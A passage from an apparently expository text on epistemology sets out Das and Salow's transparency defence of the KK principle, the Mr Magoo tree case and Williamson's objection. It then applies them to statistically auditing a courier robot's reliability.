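Das and Salow, in *Transparency and the KK Principle*, defend a version of KK based on how people find out what they know. Someone who wonders whether they know a friend's address usually just thinks of the address. Das and Salow describe this as following the rule "if p, believe that you know that p". On their account, someone *follows* the rule only if they know that p, and otherwise only *tries to* follow it. A belief that comes from following the rule is therefore always true.

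Das and Salow's test case is Mr Magoo, whose judgements of tree heights can be wrong by up to 5 inches. He looks at a 100-inch tree and knows that it is at least 95 inches tall. He could easily have judged the same of a 98-inch tree, but then he wouldn't have known it, because he could have made the same judgement about a 93-inch tree. So when he believes that he *knows* the 100-inch tree is at least 95 inches tall, it seems that he could easily have been wrong. They reply that with the 98-inch tree he would only have been trying to follow the rule, so his belief would have had a different basis and doesn't count against the belief he actually has. They argue that we need to treat ordinary deduction the same way, or people would sometimes fail to know the obvious consequences of things they know.

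Williamson answers that having the same basis is a transitive relation, so in the clock case it would have to group together all the positions of the hand or none of them. Neither result helps us decide which mistakes a person could easily have made. He thinks we should ask instead whether two beliefs have *similar* bases, since similarity isn't transitive.

Even if Das and Salow are right about knowledge, their rule wouldn't help the courier's owner. If the robot added "and I know it" to every pass, its report would be the same whether it was following the rule or only trying to, so a second audit is useful only if it brings new evidence.

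### Auditing an audit in practice

Engineers can get that evidence by running the audit on robots they know are bad, such as toy couriers whose scores they have calculated exactly. To show at 95% confidence that the audit passes fewer than 5% of these robots, they need 59 audits without a mistaken pass, which takes 272,108 trials at 4,612 trials per audit. Checking this second audit the same way would mean repeating the full set of 59 audits 59 times, or about 16 million trials.

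The engineers don't need to repeat the whole process at each level. Hoeffding's inequality is proven, and so is the 5% figure if its assumptions hold. A second audit can therefore focus on the assumptions, for instance by comparing simulated rounds with real ones or checking that the simulated days differ. If the simulator has no snow, the engineers should add some before they run another 4,612 trials.
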